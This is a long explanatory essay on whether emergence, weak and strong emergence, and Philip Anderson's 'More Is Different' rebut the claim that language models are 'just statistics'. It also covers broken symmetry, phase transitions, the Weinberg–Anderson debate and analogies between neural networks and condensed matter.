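# Emergence and "More Is Different" as Replies to "AI Is Just Statistics"

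## The "just statistics" dismissal and the emergence reply

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Critics often describe them as "just statistics", "fancy autocomplete" or "just next-word prediction", and conclude that they cannot reason or understand, or cannot be dangerous. Defenders commonly answer with emergence, the idea that a large collection of simple parts can have properties that the parts lack. Many cite the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 paper "More Is Different" that knowing the laws of the parts is far from knowing what the whole will do.

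A *reductive dismissal* is an inference from "the system is nothing but some low-level process" to "the system cannot have this ability" or "cannot pose this danger". The *emergence reply* is that a true low-level description does not settle what a system does at higher levels. A level here is a vocabulary for describing something. One can describe a person in terms of atoms, of cells, or of beliefs and plans, and all three descriptions can be true together.

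### What a language model is

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "the capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. It computes these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions with its parameters, or weights, which are stored numbers that run into the billions in a large model.

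Training sets the model's parameters. The developers feed the model stretches of text from a very large collection and compare its probabilities with the token that came next. An automatic procedure nudges the parameters to make the right token more probable. Boris the Brave, in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026), puts the number of repetitions in the tens of trillions. The error on a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the right token, so it is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The average of these errors is the training loss, and the only aim of this stage is to lower it. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

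Models of this design vary widely in size. In a 2022 paper on the abilities of language models, which the survey *Emergence* (2025) summarises, Wei and colleagues measure scale by the amount of computation, the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset.

### A wet bag of atoms and a word-guessing program

Stephen Turner, of the University of Virginia, gave the emergence reply in its popular form in his March 2026 essay *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*. In it he criticises phrases he kept seeing on social media, such as "glorified search engine" and "teaching sand to think" (the silicon in computer chips comes from sand). Turner grants that the technical descriptions are not entirely wrong. He then describes his reader in the same style, as carbon, oxygen, hydrogen, nitrogen and some trace elements obeying the laws of physics, or "a wet bag of atoms". This description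 is accurate but, in his view, useless, because it leaves out everything anyone wants to know about a person. He adds the physicist Sean Carroll's example that an astronomer can predict the Earth's path round the Sun from the position and velocity of the planet's centre of mass, without tracking individual atoms.

Turner's comparison shows that "it consists only of atoms" is not a good reason to deny that something thinks, since everybody agrees that people consist of atoms and that people think. But puddles also consist of atoms, and they do not think. We know that people differ from puddles because we have watched what people do. The comparison does not establish whether a language model is more like a person or a puddle, and Turner's essay reports no test of any model that would help to decide.

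Cory Doctorow, a Canadian-British writer and activist, starts from the same low-level description and draws the opposite lesson. He doubts that AI will improve lives or earn back its costs, although the Harvard Gazette's *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (2026) also records his moments of awe at what the latest models can do. In his 18 September post *Textured* (2026), he defends the phrase that annoys people like Turner: "When I call an LLM a word-guessing program, that's not a dismissal." He argues that guessing words has worked far better than anyone expected, which shows that people's ordinary sentences are much more regular than they believed.

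He argues that statistical extrapolation has a limit. It finds correlations in past events and projects them forward, which works well wherever the future resembles the past. Language models use a "theory-free" version, which doesn't explain why the regularities hold. But the exceptions matter most in life. A husband who predicts his wife's sentences from a record of her earlier ones will be helpless on the day she says "I want a divorce", because coping with that takes a theory of how she feels and why. A model trained only on what people already know therefore cannot, "by definition", contain any of our future surprises. Six days earlier, in *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (2026), Doctorow had used the same picture to reject reports that AI agents set their own goals.

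This is a reductive dismissal in the sense above, whatever Doctorow calls it, because the argument goes from a low-level process to a missing ability. It is much better than "it's just autocomplete" because it gives a reason why this process should have this limit. Two parts of it are open to challenge.

One problem with Doctorow's claim is the phrase "by definition". Knowing some facts is different from knowing everything that follows from them. Euclid's readers had the axioms of geometry, yet the theorems kept surprising mathematicians for two thousand years. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin collects cases of machines going beyond past human practice. AlphaEvolve, a search program that uses a language model to propose candidate solutions, worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known answer on most of them and improved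 on several. These cases count somewhat against Doctorow's claim about what such systems can contain. But Lin points out that AlphaEvolve's new results came from a search with an automatic checker, and that the method is weaker where nobody can score the candidates. Doctorow could make a narrower claim about models running alone, but would need evidence for it.

The other is the word "theory-free", which I think sums up the whole dispute. Nobody gives the model a theory of marriage before training, but the trained parameters might come to function as one, because a program with something like a theory would predict the text better. A description of what went into training does not settle whether they do.

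### The reply in four steps

Written out, the emergence reply has this form:

1. The low-level description is true. A language model does predict tokens, by arithmetic on its parameters.
2. Such a description does not settle what the system can do.
3. So "it is just statistics" does not show that the system lacks a given ability.
4. Large models do have abilities that their parts, or smaller models, lack.

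Some defenders of AI reject even step 1. The journalist Kelsey Piper did so in early 2026 in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column for the magazine The Argument. She ran GPT-2, a small, old model that had been trained only to predict the next token. Given the prompt "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with an invented clause about the first president to resign under fire. Chatbots answer such questions because their developers train them further, first to follow instructions and then with rewards for responses that people approve of. Piper argues that this makes them more than next-token predictors. One of her readers objected that every such system still outputs one token after another, and that the later training merely shifts the probabilities.

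Both are partly right. Lin calls "next-token predictor" accurate about the mechanism but misleading as a complete account of the system, and notes that the later training rewrites the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge. That training changes what the probabilities mean. In a raw model, a token's probability estimates how often that token would come next in human writing. After training with rewards, it measures only how strongly the program tends to write that token. Step 1 is therefore true if it means that the program picks tokens one at a time from a probability distribution, but false if it means that a chatbot is guessing what a human author would have written.

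The case for step 2 is that the same low-level description fits systems with very different abilities. In Piper's column, GPT-2 could not answer a schoolroom question about 1880, while Claude, asked in plain English to find a raw model that her laptop could run, downloaded and installed GPT-2 within five minutes. Both programs write one token after another, so we cannot tell from that description which of them can install software. Part of the difference lies outside the model, since Claude could issue commands to her computer. Similarly, Lin reports that GeneGPT, a language model with access to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

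Step 2 is easy to overstate, because low-level facts sometimes do settle what a system can do. For example, a device with ten bits of memory cannot hold a telephone directory. Step 2 therefore has to be the narrower claim that the description "it predicts tokens" does not settle what a system can do. A critic who, like Doctorow, adds a premise about what token prediction can never achieve has not made the mistake that step 3 exposes, and the defender then has to argue about that premise. Even when step 3 applies, it only removes a bad reason for doubting that a system has an ability, without giving any reason to believe that it does.

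Step 4 combines the claim that large models have abilities their parts lack with the claim that they have abilities smaller models lack. The first is easy to satisfy. A model can translate French although no single parameter can, but a clock can also tell the time although no single gear can. David Chalmers noted in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) that if emergence were defined this way, filing cabinets and decks of cards would have plenty of emergent properties. The second claim has to be tested by experiment, and the reply could turn out to be wrong about it.

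A related argument is often given the same name. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who dismiss AI as "just statistics" confuse what shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about sex. Likewise, training a model to predict the next token can produce internal processes that look nothing like a lookup of which token usually follows this one. He adds that the brain also learns by predicting its next sensations, which makes the parallel closer and ties it to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience. Alexander's comparison is about goals and what they produce, whereas Turner's is about parts and wholes and needs no theory of the brain. Both support step 3, but an objection to one may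 not apply to the other.

### Four things people call emergence

The word "emergence" itself makes step 4 harder to judge, because people use it for at least four different things.

By emergence, physicists often mean a **new level of description**. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), Carroll and Achyth Parola define this without appealing to surprise. Suppose a rule *E* carries a detailed state *a* of a system forward in time. A coarse-graining Φ replaces the many details with a few higher-level quantities, and a rule *F* carries those quantities forward. A higher-level theory emerges when Φ(*E*(*a*)) = *F*(Φ(*a*)), at least approximately. For example, an astronomer could follow every atom in the Earth for a year and then calculate its centre of mass, or calculate the centre of mass now and move it forward a year, and would get the same answer. This is significant because throwing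 away most of the information about a system usually ruins prediction. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell likewise say that emergence requires, at minimum, a reorganisation that supports a new, often smaller description. A language model would show this kind of emergence if someone could predict its answers from a few statements such as "it is trying to prove this by contradiction", without tracking the parameters.

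A second use of "emergence" is for **complex behaviour from simple rules**. In a note he wrote as a graduate student in 1990, Chalmers describes simple mechanisms that combine in simple ways to produce a complex and interesting function, so that "something stupid buys you something smart". His examples include the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and networks of simple artificial neurons. He excludes ordinary programs in the business language COBOL because programmers put their complexity in directly.

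Since 2022, language model researchers have mostly used "emergence" to mean a sudden gain in ability with scale. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition compares models with one another and doesn't refer to parts or levels.

In news reports and company announcements, "emergence" tends to mean an ability nobody intended. Krakauer and colleagues mention that many people were surprised that next-token prediction led to code generation and factual recall. Carroll and Parola object that what counts as unexpected is a matter of individual judgment. It can depend as much on how hard the developers looked as on the model.

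One of these senses can apply without another. Skill at arithmetic might improve smoothly with scale even though no developer aimed at it, and a company might build a larger model to get a skill that the smaller one lacked. Steps 2 and 3 of the reply need only the physicists' sense, that a low-level description can leave out higher-level truths. The experimental half of step 4 relies on the gain with scale. Mistakes arise when people treat evidence about one sense as evidence about another. A critic who shows that a sudden jump came from the scoring method has given no evidence against higher levels of description, and a company that reports being surprised has, at most, described its own expectations.

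### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers also distinguish strong from weak emergence, and many objections to the reply depend on missing this distinction. *Strong and weak emergence* (Chalmers, 2006) holds that the word "emergence" covers at least two different concepts and that it is vital to keep them separate. On the definitions in Chalmers's 2002 text, a high-level phenomenon is *strongly* emergent when truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is *weakly* emergent when those truths are merely unexpected, given the low-level principles. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) had already defined the weak kind more strictly, as a phenomenon that can be derived from the low-level rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation, which means running the rules forward step by step. Bedau argues that even a being with vastly greater powers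 of calculation would have to simulate, though it could do so faster. A looser version is enough for the argument about AI, in which the behaviour follows from the rules but in practice people discover it by observing or simulating the system.

Few scientists accept strong emergence. Bedau calls it "uncomfortably like magic". Carroll and Parola argue that if consciousness were strongly emergent, modern physics would have to make wrong predictions about the electrons in a human brain. Chalmers, who thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, avoids this conflict by suggesting that a new quality might accompany certain physical states without changing the path of any particle.

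The emergence reply needs only weak emergence, so it doesn't depend on how that quarrel is settled. Everything a language model writes follows from its parameters, the input and the random draws, and a patient enough person could work through the arithmetic on paper. Steps 1 to 4 are consistent with this, so a critic who takes "emergence" to mean that something extra enters the machine is attacking a claim that isn't part of the reply. But if Chalmers is right that consciousness is strongly emergent, then an argument based on weak emergence gives no support to the idea that a language model is conscious, however many abilities the model has.

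## Anderson's argument that reducing is not constructing

Philip Anderson studied the physics of solids and liquids at Bell Laboratories. His paper *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), which defenders of AI now cite, grew out of a lecture he gave in La Jolla, California, in 1967. In it, he opposes other physicists who held that the only fundamental science is the search for the basic laws of nature, and he quotes a well-known passage by the theoretical physicist Victor Weisskopf as an example. Weisskopf divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena using known laws. He counted high-energy physics as intensive, and solid state physics and perhaps biology as extensive.

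Anderson had heard a leader in materials science quote the passage at a meeting on fundamental problems in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. The speaker urged his audience to accept that few or no such problems existed and that only extensive science remained. He seemed to Anderson to equate extensive science with designing devices.

### The reductionist and constructionist hypotheses

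Anderson replies by separating two claims that his opponents treated as one. The *reductionist hypothesis* is that everything, including minds and living bodies, obeys the same few fundamental laws. He accepts it and thinks that nearly all working scientists do. The *constructionist hypothesis* is that one could start from those laws and work out everything else. He rejects it and points out that it does not follow from the first. As a rough comparison, every chess game obeys rules that a child can learn in an afternoon, but a player who knows only the rules does not know how to defend a weak pawn.

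He then arranges the sciences in a rough hierarchy, in which the things that science X studies obey the laws of science Y:

| Science X | Science Y |
|---|---|
| Solid state or many-body physics | Elementary particle physics |
| Chemistry | Many-body physics |
| Molecular biology | Chemistry |
| Cell biology | Molecular biology |
| … | … |
| Psychology | Physiology |
| Social sciences | Psychology |

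Anderson argues that a science is not just an application of the one below it: "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry." In his view, each step up takes new laws and concepts, and finding them requires as much creativity as the step below did.

People cite Anderson in reply to "a chatbot is just applied statistics" because it sounds like "biology is just applied chemistry", but the two remarks deny different things. Weisskopf was classifying kinds of research, not denying that metals can conduct electricity or that animals can see. Anderson answers that research at the higher levels is as fundamental as any other. His reason is that having the laws of the parts is not enough, and the emergence reply uses only this reason, in its step 2.

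Anderson says that all ordinary matter obeys simple electrodynamics and quantum theory, and that the change with scale happens within those laws. He is not claiming that large things obey different fundamental laws from small ones.

### From ammonia to sugar

Anderson explains how more of the same can produce something different through *broken symmetry*, in which a large system settles into a state with less symmetry than the laws that govern it. He introduces the idea with a puzzle from graduate school. Chemists describe the ammonia molecule as a pyramid, with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top and three positively charged hydrogen atoms at the base. Its negative and positive ends should give it an electric dipole moment, but Anderson's professor was proving in his lectures that no object has one.

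The proof covers only stationary states, which do not change over time, and the ammonia pyramid is not stationary. About 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second, the nitrogen passes through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out. It does this by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to get over. The stationary state is an equal combination, or superposition, of the pyramid and its inverse, in which the two dipoles cancel.

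In Anderson's simplified account, quantum mechanics always provides a way from one state to another unless symmetry forbids it. The symmetry here is parity, which means that the relevant laws do not distinguish left-handed from right-handed arrangements. A lopsided state will therefore drift into its mirror image. Only an equal mixture of the two can be stationary, so a stationary state must be as symmetrical as the laws.

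Anderson then compares ammonia with heavier molecules. Phosphine, which has phosphorus in place of nitrogen, weighs twice as much and, he says, inverts at one-tenth the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still and has never shown a measurable rate of inversion, although in theory it would eventually invert. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, does not invert at all. Every sugar molecule that a living thing makes twists the same way and stays that way, so chemists have to ignore inversion and treat the handedness as fixed. Anderson writes that the symmetry laws have been "not repealed, but broken". They still hold on average in ordinary chemical reactions, which produce equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules when they make sugar from scratch, while only living matter produces unequal numbers.

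How can size make this difference if the laws stay the same? The textbook approximation for tunnelling gives a rate proportional to

exp(−(1/ħ) ∫ √(2*m*(*V* − *E*)) d*x*),

where *m* is the mass that has to move, *V* − *E* is how far the barrier rises above the available energy, the integral runs across the width of the barrier, and ħ is a constant of nature. Mass, height and width all sit in the exponent, so modest increases in them cut the rate enormously. If many atoms have to move together, each one adds to the exponent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every extra atom cut the rate tenfold. Starting from ammonia's rate, 29 extra atoms would be enough to bring it down to about one inversion in a hundred billion years, several times the age of the universe.

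Anderson's clearest case is a ferroelectric crystal, which has a dipole that an electric field can reverse. The state with the opposite dipole has exactly the same energy, but the crystal is so large that neither heat nor tunnelling would switch it from one state to the other in the lifetime of the universe. For practical purposes the dipole is permanent, although the laws of physics favour neither direction. Anderson ends his paper with a joke about such changes of quantity into quality, in which F. Scott Fitzgerald remarks that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway answers that they have more money.

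### The phosphine figure

Anderson's inversion rate for phosphine is badly wrong. Inversion splits a molecule's energy levels into close pairs, and the gap within a pair gives the inversion rate. Ammonia's gap is about 0.79 cm⁻¹ (the unit spectroscopists use for energy), or about 24 billion inversions a second, which agrees well enough with Anderson's figure. For phosphine, *Tunnelling splitting in the phosphine molecule* (Sousa-Silva, Tennyson and Yurchenko, 2016) reports that nobody had observed a gap in more than 80 years of trying. It calculates a gap of at most about 10⁻¹⁰ cm⁻¹ for the molecule in its lowest state, or roughly three inversions a second. Phosphine therefore inverts several billion times more slowly than ammonia, whereas Anderson gave a factor of ten. According to *Symmetry classification of hyperfine rovibrational molecular phase space* (2026), a later search among phosphine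 molecules that were already vibrating strongly, which speeds up inversion, also found no gap.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the barrier. *A variationally computed room temperature line list for AsH3* (2019) gives a height of 1,786.8 cm⁻¹ for ammonia and a calculated 11,130 cm⁻¹ for phosphine, whose barrier is also wider. Total weight is a poor guide to the size of the gap. Replacing ammonia's hydrogen with deuterium, its heavier form, adds less than a fifth to the molecule's weight but reduces the measured gap fifteenfold, from 0.794 to 0.053 cm⁻¹, according to *Theory of the colossal Van-der-Waals binding in soft and hard condensed matter*.

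The correction partly helps Anderson, because it means a molecule can become stuck in a lopsided state even sooner than he thought. But it spoils his illustration. Ammonia and phosphine both have four atoms, so the number of parts cannot explain why ammonia flips billions of times a second and phosphine hardly ever does. Bromochlorofluoromethane has only five atoms, and it also has stable left-handed and right-handed forms. In small molecules, the strength and arrangement of the bonds matter more than the number of atoms. The argument that number alone makes a difference has to depend on crystals and other large bodies.

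### Why the change is sharp only for infinitely many particles

Large bodies also undergo phase transitions, abrupt changes such as boiling, freezing or a piece of iron becoming magnetic. Anderson says that these become mathematically sharp only in "the *N* → ∞ limit", where *N* is the number of particles. This follows from how physicists calculate the behaviour of matter, and it affects whether anyone can construct the whole from the parts.

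Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose a system can be in many detailed states *s*, each with an energy *H*(*s*). At temperature *T*, the probability of each state is proportional to exp(−*H*(*s*)/*kT*), where *k* is a constant. The sum of these terms over all states is *Z*, and the free energy is *F* = −*kT* ln *Z*. Physicists get the bulk properties from the slopes of *F*. For example, a magnet's magnetisation is, up to a sign, the slope of *F* as the external magnetic field changes, so a jump in magnetisation requires a kink in *F*. But with finitely many particles, under widely applicable assumptions, *Z* is a sum of smooth positive terms, so its logarithm is also smooth, *F* has no kinks, and the magnetisation has no true jumps.

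The Ising model, a simplified magnet, illustrates this. Each site on a grid holds a "spin" of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. A single spin responds gradually to an outside magnetic field. Its average value is tanh *h*, which rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as *h*, the field's strength relative to the temperature, increases. In a larger grid at low temperature, neighbours keep one another from flipping for longer as the field reverses, and then most of them flip within a narrow range around zero. The curve gets steeper as sites are added, but it becomes vertical only with infinitely many sites.

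In 1952 Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee found another way to see where the kink comes from. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2011) uses it as its main illustration. For a gas of at most *N* particles, *Z* is a polynomial in a quantity *z* that depends on the temperature and on how readily particles enter the container. A phase transition can occur only at a value of *z* that has zeros of the polynomial arbitrarily close to it. The polynomial's coefficients are all positive, and so is *z* for any actual gas, so the zeros must lie elsewhere among the complex numbers. As *N* grows there are more of them, and in the limit they can form a curve that crosses the positive real axis, with the gas changing phase at the crossing.

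Physicists took some time to accept that a theory of phase transitions needs an infinite system. At a 1937 meeting in memory of the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals, Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote. Butterfield admits that the argument is not a rigorous theorem, that most systems lack a well-defined limit, and that some physicists have built theories of phase transitions in finite systems. But he considers the argument robust and quotes the physicist Leo Kadanoff's amendment to Anderson's title, "more is the same; infinitely more is different".

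The water in a kettle boils even though it contains finitely many molecules. Butterfield adopts the philosopher Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system undergoes a phase transition when its free energy would have a kink in the infinite limit. One can also require the system to be large enough, though this is vague, as is the word "boil".

### Does construction fail in practice or in principle?

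Anderson's wording leaves it unclear whether construction is impossible in principle or only in practice. He calls synthesis "all but impossible", which describes a practical difficulty. But he also says that anyone deriving the shape of an atomic nucleus from the fundamental laws would have to do "two impossible things", solving a problem with infinitely many bodies and then applying the answer to a finite one. The second remark is too strong as a general claim, because in 1944 Lars Onsager exactly solved an infinite problem, the two-dimensional Ising model with no external magnetic field.

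His best historical example, superconductivity, supports the practical reading. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Anderson says physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain this for 30 years before anybody did so. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the explanation in 1957, using those laws and adding no new ones. Physicists had lacked an idea about how electrons behave together, in this case a broken symmetry of an unfamiliar kind. Thirty years of failure by able people is good evidence that the consequences of known laws can be very hard to work out, but not that they don't follow from those laws.

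Anderson also challenges his readers to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without ever using the picture of a lopsided pyramid. The phosphine calculation is a fair test of how far people can now go. Sousa-Silva and colleagues numerically solved the quantum equation for the motion of the molecule's nuclei, once with an energy surface computed from theory and once with one adjusted to fit measured spectra. The predicted splittings agreed to four significant figures, so the answer did follow from the laws without help from the measurements. But an earlier version of their calculation had treated phosphine as rigid, which ruled out inversion. They had to change its symmetry and add the umbrella-like motion between the two pyramids, and they knew to do this because they already had the picture Anderson described.

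The emergence reply needs only weak emergence, so the practical reading of Anderson's argument is enough. If physicists could not derive superconductivity from complete laws in 30 years, a critic is unlikely to work out reliably from "it predicts tokens" what a system cannot do. The claim that such derivations are impossible in principle is much stronger. Mathematicians have proved something like it for certain questions about idealised infinite lattices, but Anderson's 1972 argument does not use such results.

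### Butterfield's reconciliation

Butterfield, a philosopher of physics at Cambridge, argues that the same phenomenon can be both emergent and reducible, although many philosophers and physicists treat emergence and reduction as opposites. He defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with some reference class, such as the system's parts. He defines reduction as deducing the higher-level theory's claims from the lower-level theory, using added definitions that link the two vocabularies.

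These definitions are in tension, because a valid deduction never gives more than its premises contain. Butterfield answers that the deduction can take a limit, and what is true at the limit can differ in kind from what is true on the way there. One of his examples is Henri Poincaré's roulette wheel, which has many narrow arcs that alternate between red and black. As the number of arcs grows, the chance of red approaches one half for almost any way the croupier might spin the wheel. These even odds can be proved as a theorem, but they are also new, since the croupier's way of spinning has no such balance, and robust, since changing the croupier makes no difference.

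Butterfield's examples also include fractals and phase transitions. He claims that in the infinite limit, one can deduce the strong form of the new behaviour, such as a perfectly sharp transition. He also claims that a weaker but still striking form, such as a very steep rise, already occurs in finite systems, and that this weaker form is the one that exists in the physical world. He thinks this explains some of the disagreement over reduction. People who consider only finite systems will fail to derive the sharp transition and call it irreducible, while people who allow the limit will derive it and conclude that the reduction succeeds.

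A critic could object that Butterfield makes emergence compatible with reduction only by choosing an easy definition, since philosophers who define emergence as irreducibility rule out any case that is both. His companion paper, *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), grants that his sense of emergence is weaker than some philosophers' proposals. He also does not claim that every emergent phenomenon is reducible, and *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) takes his message to be that emergence and reducibility neither imply nor exclude each other. But a defender of Anderson needs only their compatibility, since deriving higher-level behaviour from the laws below does not show that the behaviour isn't novel.

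### Weinberg's answer

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg had a practical reason to disagree with Anderson. In 1987 Congress was considering the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator in a ring about 53 miles round, estimated to cost 4.4 billion dollars. Weinberg testified in favour and Anderson against. Weinberg (1987), in *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, concedes much of what Anderson had said. He writes that someone with a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would have a huge amount of data and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. He accepts that new concepts emerge at higher levels and cites "More Is Different" as a neat summary of the point. He also agrees that solid state physicists already know all the particle physics they need.

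Weinberg objects that this misses what is special about particle physics. Scientists explain one generalisation by another. For example, Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and quantum mechanics explains chemistry. If you follow these "arrows of explanation" backwards by repeatedly asking "why?", they seem to converge on the laws of the smallest things. Weinberg calls this "objective reductionism" and says it is a fact about nature, not a research plan. He says nobody doubts that real materials have phase transitions because of the properties of their particles, however many new ideas people needed to understand them.

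The weak point is the phrase "in principle". Weinberg can say that a large enough computer could calculate chemistry from physics, because a method exists. But he wrote in 1987 that nobody had a method for nuclei, and he admits he is unsure what it means to say that the theory of quarks explains them in principle. His confidence comes from past successes, which are a good reason for it but don't show how to derive nuclei from quarks.

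Weinberg sharpened the position in a 1995 essay in The New York Review of Books by separating reductionism as a research programme from reductionism as a view of nature. A forecaster does better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but no laws of weather stand apart from physics. He thinks the reductionist view is valuable mainly for what it excludes, such as a life force. The ten-bit device that cannot hold a telephone directory is a small example of the same kind of exclusion.

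In his review of Weinberg's *Facing Up*, Anderson (2002) says he agrees with 99 per cent of Weinberg's opinions and discusses the rest. He writes that science is "more web than tree", and that principles such as broken symmetry, irreversibility and adaptive evolution connect many sciences without necessarily depending on the details of the underlying particles. He therefore rejects Weinberg's statement that biology and economics have no free-standing principles.

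Defining "free-standing" resolves much of this disagreement. Each magnet's behaviour follows from its own atoms, as Weinberg says. But quite different atoms, or the plus and minus signs of the Ising model, produce the same pattern, so an explanation of why magnets in general behave this way can omit most of the atomic details. The remaining dispute is over which kind of explanation deserves more prestige and, in 1987, more funding.

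### Anderson's own caution

Near the end of the 1972 paper, Anderson tries to extend broken symmetry beyond inert matter. Crystals repeat regularly, whereas DNA is regular but varies from one unit to the next, which lets it carry information as a line of type does. Living things also use regular timing, for instance to extract energy and handle signals. Specialised functions might come next. He describes these later steps as piling "speculation on speculation", and he offers no mathematics for them like that for magnets and superconductors.

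Anderson then warns that there "may well be no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in simple many-body physics and chemistry and the way it appears in truly complex biological and cultural systems. He is willing to generalise only that constructing a system from its parts is nearly hopeless, while analysing it into its parts can be very productive. Understanding broken symmetry in superconductors led Brian Josephson to predict a new effect in the currents between them, and reducing genetics to biochemistry transformed biology. Anderson complains about molecular biologists who want to reduce everything about people to "only" chemistry, but he also rejects the advice that each science should keep to its own field. Quoting him to suggest that there is no point in studying a system's parts therefore misrepresents his view. Anyone who applies his argument to brains, economies or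 neural networks has to show separately that it holds there, because he did not claim that it would.

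## Whether Anderson's argument applies to trained networks

Anderson left open whether his argument holds outside simple physics and chemistry, but many writers on AI assume it does. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* takes from him the idea that quantitative changes can bring qualitatively new phenomena, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites him as a reason to expect large networks to reorganise abruptly. *What's in an embedding?* (2024) compares autocomplete to Newton's law *F* = *ma*. Every collision between gas molecules obeys Newton's law, but physicists needed the new concepts of statistical mechanics to describe a gas as a whole. The paper claims that GPT-3.5 likewise autocompletes one token at a time, but its overall behaviour differs in kind from that of its small predecessor GPT-1.

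### Matching the terms

A neural network consists of artificial neurons, also called nodes. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The analogy with matter then goes roughly like this:

| Physics | Neural network | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Neurons, or weights | Both are simple and numerous, but trained neurons are not alike |
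| Laws of nature | Each neuron's arithmetic, and the training rule | Good |
| Energy | Training loss | Good mathematically |
| Temperature | Scale | Poor |
| Order parameter, such as magnetisation | Score on a test | Doubtful |
| Phase | Having or lacking an ability | Doubtful |

Writers disagree about which parts of a neural network correspond to atoms. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a paper that tests language models on data from condensed matter physics, compares neurons to atoms and a whole network to a material. The Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, compares weights to particles. Each comparison makes sense for a different process, and developers know the exact "law" for both. When someone uses a finished model, its weights stay fixed and its neurons affect one another, so the law is each neuron's arithmetic. During training the weights change,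 and the law is the rule for adjusting them.

Ganguli gives the best reason to take the analogy seriously. A cooling material settles into states of lower energy, and training moves a network towards lower loss. Energy and loss are both functions of billions of variables, so some of the same mathematics applies to both. That mathematics suggests why training doesn't get stuck at a poor set of weights. Training is stuck only where the loss rises in every direction. If each of a billion directions were equally likely to lead up or down, independently of the others, the chance that all of them led up would be 1 in 2^1,000,000,000. Ganguli says that such points typically occur only where the loss is already close to its minimum. Physics has also contributed to the design of networks. In 1982 John Hopfield based a model of memory on magnetic spins, and it led to forerunners of modern deep learning.

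Temperature is the worst match for scale because it is a single number. *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that researchers plot "scale" along one axis, but it stands for a huge body of interdependent text, billions of interdependent parameters, or both. Heating a block of iron gives its atoms no information, while doubling the training text adds facts and worked examples. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, adds that transitions in matter, such as water boiling, happen at a critical value of something like temperature, and that the large number of particles is only a precondition.

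*What is emergence, after all?* (2025) instead compares abilities that appear at sufficient scale to temperature, a concept that has meaning only for large numbers of particles. But a gas does not acquire a temperature at some threshold number of molecules. The average energy of its molecules just becomes a steadier and more useful quantity as their number grows.

Physicists usually identify a new phase by its order parameter, a quantity such as magnetisation that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. *Reviewing emergent computational abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a blog post that compares language models with condensed matter, notes that physicists have often needed brilliant insight to find the right order parameter, while language model researchers are still struggling to agree on measures that show any clear discontinuity. Some apparent jumps in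 performance become smooth when researchers change the scoring method.

Trained networks and matter near a phase transition both follow power laws. *CME-SpectrumBench* notes that boiling water and iron becoming magnetic follow the same power laws, although the materials have little in common. For language models, Havlík cites the finding of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) that performance follows a power law in parameters, data and computation over more than six orders of magnitude, and depends only weakly on the network's shape. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell treat such a law as the baseline rather than as evidence of a phase transition. In their view, a reorganisation would show up as a break in the law, with different exponents at different sizes, so an unbroken power law is evidence that the network has not reorganised as it grew.

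### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

The main objection to using Anderson's argument for AI rests on the difference between identical atoms and individually tuned weights. David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, and the neuroscientist John Krakauer distinguish two ways in which a system can come to have structure. In *knowledge-out* systems, large numbers of simple, nearly identical parts produce complex structure by interacting. In quartz, for example, silicon and oxygen atoms bonded under high pressure form a crystal that generates a voltage when squeezed, although nobody designed the atoms to do this. In *knowledge-in* systems, such as organisms, brains and economies, the structure comes from a rich environment, and learning or evolution adjusts the parts one by one.

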